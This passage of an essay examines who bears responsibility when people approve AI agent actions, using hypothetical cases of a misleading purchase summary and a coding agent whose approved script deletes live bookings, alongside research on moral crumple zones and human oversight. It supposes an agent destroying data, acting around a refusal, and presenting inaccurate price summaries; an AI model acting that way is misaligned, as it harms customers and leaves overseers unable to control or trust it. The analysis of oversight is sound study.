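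This time, the prompt says "Train to Boston, $390. Approve?" and leaves out $510 of extras. Ana taps the button and pays $900.

If the booking site wrote the prompt, Ana has the stronger claim against the site, since a buyer can usually cancel a contract she entered because of a false statement about the price. If the site quoted $900 correctly and the assistant's company wrote the misleading summary, the site did nothing wrong and can probably keep the money. Ana would then claim against the assistant's company, much as Moffatt did against the airline. She relied on the company's summary and paid $510 more than she had agreed to.

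The deciding record is the screen Ana saw, because a log entry marked "approved" doesn't show what she approved. Courts already look for this kind of evidence in ordinary online disputes. According to National Law Review's *Court Finds that MLB’s Arbitration Clause Doesn’t Cover the Bases*, a New York judge refused in September 2026 to send most claims over stolen baseball tickets to arbitration, partly because the record didn't show whether and when most of the plaintiffs had seen a screen requiring them to accept the new terms. Moffatt had a screenshot, but few people take one before they approve a purchase, so Ana would probably depend on the assistant's company to have kept the exact prompt. If it hadn't, a court might draw the same kind of conclusion the tribunal drew from the airline's missing evidence.

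A signed mandate could make Ana's position worse. If her phone signed a cart for $900 while the screen showed $390, the company would have cryptographic proof of her consent to a price she never saw. The law is unsettled on how much a court would trust the signature over the screen, and on how closely she should have checked. The tribunal in *Moffatt* didn't expect a customer to follow a link and compare two pages, but another court might expect more of Ana if the full price was one tap away.

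## Is it fair to blame the person who approved?

A court can make a company pay for harm that nobody there could have prevented, but most people think it's unfair to blame someone for something they couldn't control.

Suppose Lena, a developer at the booking site, spends an afternoon working with a coding agent. She has approved 49 of its requests, all harmless. The 50th is a request to run a script called `cleanup.sh`. She clicks "allow", and the script deletes customers' bookings, including Ana's. The log shows that Lena approved the request at 4:52 p.m.

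Lena's manager might say the prompt was there so she would check. Lena might answer that it showed her only a file name.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody has enough control over some machines to deserve the blame for what they do. An ordinary machine comes with a manual describing how it will behave, and an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine behaves differently, we hold the manufacturer responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

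A machine that learns while people use it doesn't fit either case. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias thinks we won't give up such machines, so we have to address the responsibility gap.

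The model in Lena's agent usually doesn't change while she works, so its maker can at least test the version she uses. But the agent's behaviour also depends on the files and messages it reads, which the maker can't foresee, so the argument still largely holds.

An approval prompt gives a person the last word, but this may not close the gap. Matthias considers a similar solution for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer: an expert would verify each result and take responsibility for it. But the machine is meant for places that have no expert, and it would be unnecessary if an expert were always available. This objection is weaker for coding agents, since reading a command can be quicker than writing it, but it becomes stronger as the number of actions grows. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) doubts that requiring a human in the loop would solve the problem, because agents may make hundreds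 of decisions across a network.

Some people deny that there is a gap, and they can point out that using an unpredictable machine is itself a choice. If Lena settled an important question by tossing a coin, she couldn't blame the coin. Similarly, her employer chose to give an unpredictable agent access to live bookings. Matthias partly agrees. He says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but he treats that as separate from responsibility for the particular failure. The distinction matters little when someone took an unreasonable risk, because we can blame them for taking it.

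It matters more when everyone took reasonable care. Even then, we may not need anyone to blame. Matthias says that if a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm, we don't blame the technician, and society bears the cost. Lena's case is probably different, because somebody could easily have kept the agent away from the live database.

Another reply comes from Roorda, who argues that autonomous weapons create no gap in responsibility if commanders follow NATO's rules for choosing targets. Either the weapon acts as they intended, or they used it in the wrong conditions and are to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, answer that a rule can require a commander to understand a weapon without giving her the ability to do so. The same goes for a company policy that tells developers to check every command.

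### The moral crumple zone

When no one is clearly responsible for a failure, people may soon find someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

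One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

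Two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". This referred to the operators' errors, although other people had designed the control room. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

The operators did shut off the pumps, and Elish doesn't claim they were blameless. She objects that the public story singled them out and left out people who had as much control or more. Lena is in a similar position. She made the final mistake, but someone else decided that the prompt would show a file name and not the deletion. People in a moral crumple zone have reason to fear punishment but no room to make decisions, and *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that people who answer for an organisation's results need both.

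Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its manufacturer. The operators had no way to see the malfunction. Elish also notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the software error. This suggests timing could hurt Lena, because her manager can find her name in the log within minutes, but it may take weeks to work out why the prompt was so uninformative.

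People can also blame themselves for a system's failure. Elish warns that those who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. If Ana approved a prompt that showed $390 and then paid $900, she might blame herself for not checking and never dispute the charge.

### Tracking and tracing

Some critics of autonomous weapons want a human operator to make a decision shortly before each attack, much as Lena does before each command. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this isn't enough for control and isn't always necessary. A person can be in the loop while, in a phrase they quote, "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". They propose two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

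The first is tracking, which means the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, and would act differently if either were different. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background, so it mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf.

Lena's agent could fail in the same way. Suppose that whenever she asked it to free up disk space, it deleted the largest files. For weeks, those were temporary files that nobody needed. Then the bookings database became the largest file, and the agent deleted it. Its earlier results had been good, but it had never responded to her reason for wanting some files deleted and others kept.

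A company can also improve tracking by changing the agent's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. For Lena, the equivalent would be a copy of the database that the agent can damage without harming customers.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects.

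The same person must meet both halves of this condition. Suppose the agent's designers know that prompts don't show what a script does, but assume that users will check. Lena knows that her employer expects her to check, but assumes that the agent would warn her about a deletion. Lena then feels responsible for how the system is used, but only the designers understand it, and they don't feel responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders and consider it a responsibility gap.

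A log can't show that the tracing condition is met. The entry "`cleanup.sh`, approved by Lena, 4:52 p.m." would look the same whether she had studied every line of the script or clicked without looking. The company could also record whether she opened the script and what training she had received, which would give some evidence of what she understood.

Logging and tracing also differ in timing. A log helps only after the agent has acted, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that someone can prevent the harm and is motivated to do so. That person has to be in place before the agent starts.

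### The fiftieth prompt

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively, and Lena only partly meets them.

| Condition | What it requires | Lena at the 50th prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the outcome | Yes, if "deny" really stops the deletion |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to avert it | Doubtful, because she sees only a file name |
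| Self-control | She can choose a course of action and follow it through | Weaker after 49 similar prompts |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent harm, while giving other interests their due | Mixed, if she also has a deadline |

Causal power is her strongest point, but a "deny" button can be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, one that only seems to make a difference. The button would be a pseudo-option if the agent deleted the bookings another way after she refused.

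Her knowledge is harder to assess because she could have opened the script. If that takes two minutes, she could reasonably do it once, but doing it for all 50 requests would take an hour and 40 minutes. She had no particular reason to check this one.

As for self-control, Sterz and colleagues say that oversight becomes ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person can't keep her mind from wandering. They also discuss "learned carelessness", in which people stop checking a system because nothing has gone wrong for a while, and say it could be a failure of self-control or of intentions. The difference affects how much blame Lena deserves. She is largely excused if hardly anyone could have stayed alert, but not if she decided at the tenth prompt that checking wasn't worth the trouble.

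Lena's intentions may conflict because she is both the overseer and the person who needs the work finished. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a manager who has to hire the best candidates while checking the hiring software for unfairness. The threat of blame could make Lena more careful, but it could also backfire. Sterz and colleagues point out that if people have to justify themselves every time they overrule a system, they may let its mistakes stand.

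According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. So if Lena wasn't responsible because she had too little knowledge or self-control, she wasn't an effective safeguard either. Her employer can't consistently accept that excuse and still claim that her approval kept customers safe.

Read literally, this definition excuses people who chose not to find out. The tracing condition handles this better because it also counts someone who was in a position to understand.

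In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied overseers' sense of responsibility. They had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever the person did.

People who had only one action available felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt that they knew less and had contributed less to causing it. Whether the others had two, four or six actions to choose from made no significant difference. People in every group could also reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this was probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone.

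The group with one action could only accept or reject the system's choice, like someone with an approval prompt. But Lena had more of a choice than they did, because her refusal would have saved the bookings. Also, the experiment measured what people felt, and people can feel blameless even when they are to blame.

### When oversight protects a flawed system

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world, most of them laws or bills. The algorithms help officials decide matters such as who gets welfare benefits or whether to release a defendant before trial. Green finds two flaws in the policies. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do the checking the policies expect of them. Second, having a human involved makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets vendors and agencies shift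 responsibility to low-level staff.

The argument also applies to agents. A company could advertise that a person approves every action, even though most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. If customers trust the agent because of that promise, the approval prompts have helped sell the system without making it safe.

The best reply is that people sometimes catch errors, and good design can help them. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and cite cases where operators noticed automated systems' mistakes. They also describe a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains one answer, the system goes ahead, and if it contains several, a person chooses. On certain tasks, this made the joint decisions more accurate.

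This reply shows that Green's first flaw isn't inevitable, but it doesn't justify a policy that requires human oversight without checking whether the person can do it. Green doesn't want to abandon human oversight either. He would have an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. He uses "human oversight" to mean only judgement at the moment of each decision, so his criticism doesn't apply to limits set in advance. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often oversight works. The booking site could settle that for its own prompts by planting harmless test commands and counting how many its developers catch.

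### How four designs divide responsibility

Lena's share of the blame depends partly on which decisions the software left to her.

| Design | What Lena decides | Who else could have prevented the deletion | When more of the blame is hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for each action | Whether to run `cleanup.sh` | Whoever designed the prompt or set her workload | The prompt showed the deletion and she had time to read it |
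| Standing rules | Whether scripts can run without a prompt | The company that offered such a broad rule | She knew the rule would cover live data |
| Automated review | What to ask for, and whether to rely on the review | The company that built the reviewer | She used it for a task that she knew needed her own check |
| Limits set by an administrator | What to ask for within the limits | The administrator, and the employer who chose the limits | She found a way around them |

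Asking Lena to approve each action links her most closely to the harm, so this design is the most likely to create a moral crumple zone. With a standing rule, she isn't involved when the script runs, but she can still be responsible because she made the rule. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but could decide whether to drink. The comparison is fair only if Lena could foresee what her rule would allow. Most drivers know what alcohol does, but a developer may not realise that permission to run any script includes permission to delete a database.

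The company that built the automated reviewer knows how often it misses dangerous actions, and Lena knows which data her customers can't do without. If neither tells the other, there may be no one who knows enough to meet the tracing condition. The company deserves more of the blame if it turned the review on by default without saying clearly what it misses.

An administrator who sets limits can take her time, ask colleagues and test the result, which Lena can't do at 4:52 p.m. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) would place responsibility entirely on the people who configure an agent's operating limits, so that companies can't blame the agent's apparent judgement. That is a good starting point, but placing responsibility entirely on them would excuse a vendor whose software ignored the limits. It could also make a new crumple zone of a junior administrator who accepted the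 default settings because her employer gave her an hour to set everything up.

### When accepting the role means accepting the blame

Lena's manager could still object that she chose to supervise an agent, knowing that checking its requests was part of the job. Elish cites a similar rule in aviation, a US regulation that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls.

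This objection has some force because roles create duties. If nobody is watching the pool, we blame the lifeguard more than the swimmers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that people in such roles have a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have inspected the cockpit but didn't may be responsible when the controls later leave her no good option.

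But the pilot also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed at their job and she couldn't have known, the responsibility may lie with them. Designers also have a duty not to make her checks impossible or unduly difficult. So accepting a role transfers responsibility to a person only if they could find out what they were agreeing to do and had the means to do it.

The manager's objection would hold for an engineer who agrees to review five changes a day to a live system, sees exactly what each one does, and can delay any of them without penalty. If she approves a deletion without reading it, she deserves much of the blame. The objection would not hold for a developer whose employer switches on an agent that sends her 200 approval prompts a day, then complains when she falls behind.

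Lena is probably somewhere in between. She may not have been able to read every script, but she could have told her manager that she had stopped reading them. If she knew she had stopped and said nothing, she bears some blame for her silence, even if the approval itself was excusable. If she warned her manager and nothing changed, most of that blame passes to the manager.

The case for blaming the person who approved is weakest for Ana. She clicked through a setup screen to get help with a train ticket, and nobody trained or paid her to supervise software. She should still read a short, accurate prompt about her own money.

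### How observers assign blame

What happens to Lena depends on what her colleagues and customers think is fair, and experiments give conflicting answers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) reviews two studies of self-driving cars. Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. Who gets more blame seems to depend on the comparison. Awad and colleagues compared two drivers in the same car, which is closer to Lena's situation, so their result suggests that people would blame her more than the agent.

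*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) suggests the opposite. Participants judged how far a user and an AI system had caused a crime, in scenarios such as one where the AI told the user to make money by hacking bank accounts. The results fit earlier work in which people saw whoever carried out an act as more of a cause than whoever prompted it. By that logic, observers would see the agent as the main cause of the deletion, since it ran the script. But causing harm is not the same as deserving blame, and the paper also cites a finding that people blame a system less than a human for the same decision.

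People may also divide the blame differently from the costs. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* cites a study in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more. Lena's colleagues could therefore think she was careless and still expect the agent's maker to pay for most of the damage.

None of these scenarios includes an approval prompt. A more direct experiment would show observers the same deletion and vary what the prompt said and how many other prompts Lena had already answered. If observers blamed her as much for approving a prompt that showed only a file name as for approving one with a clear warning, that would be good evidence of a moral crumple zone.
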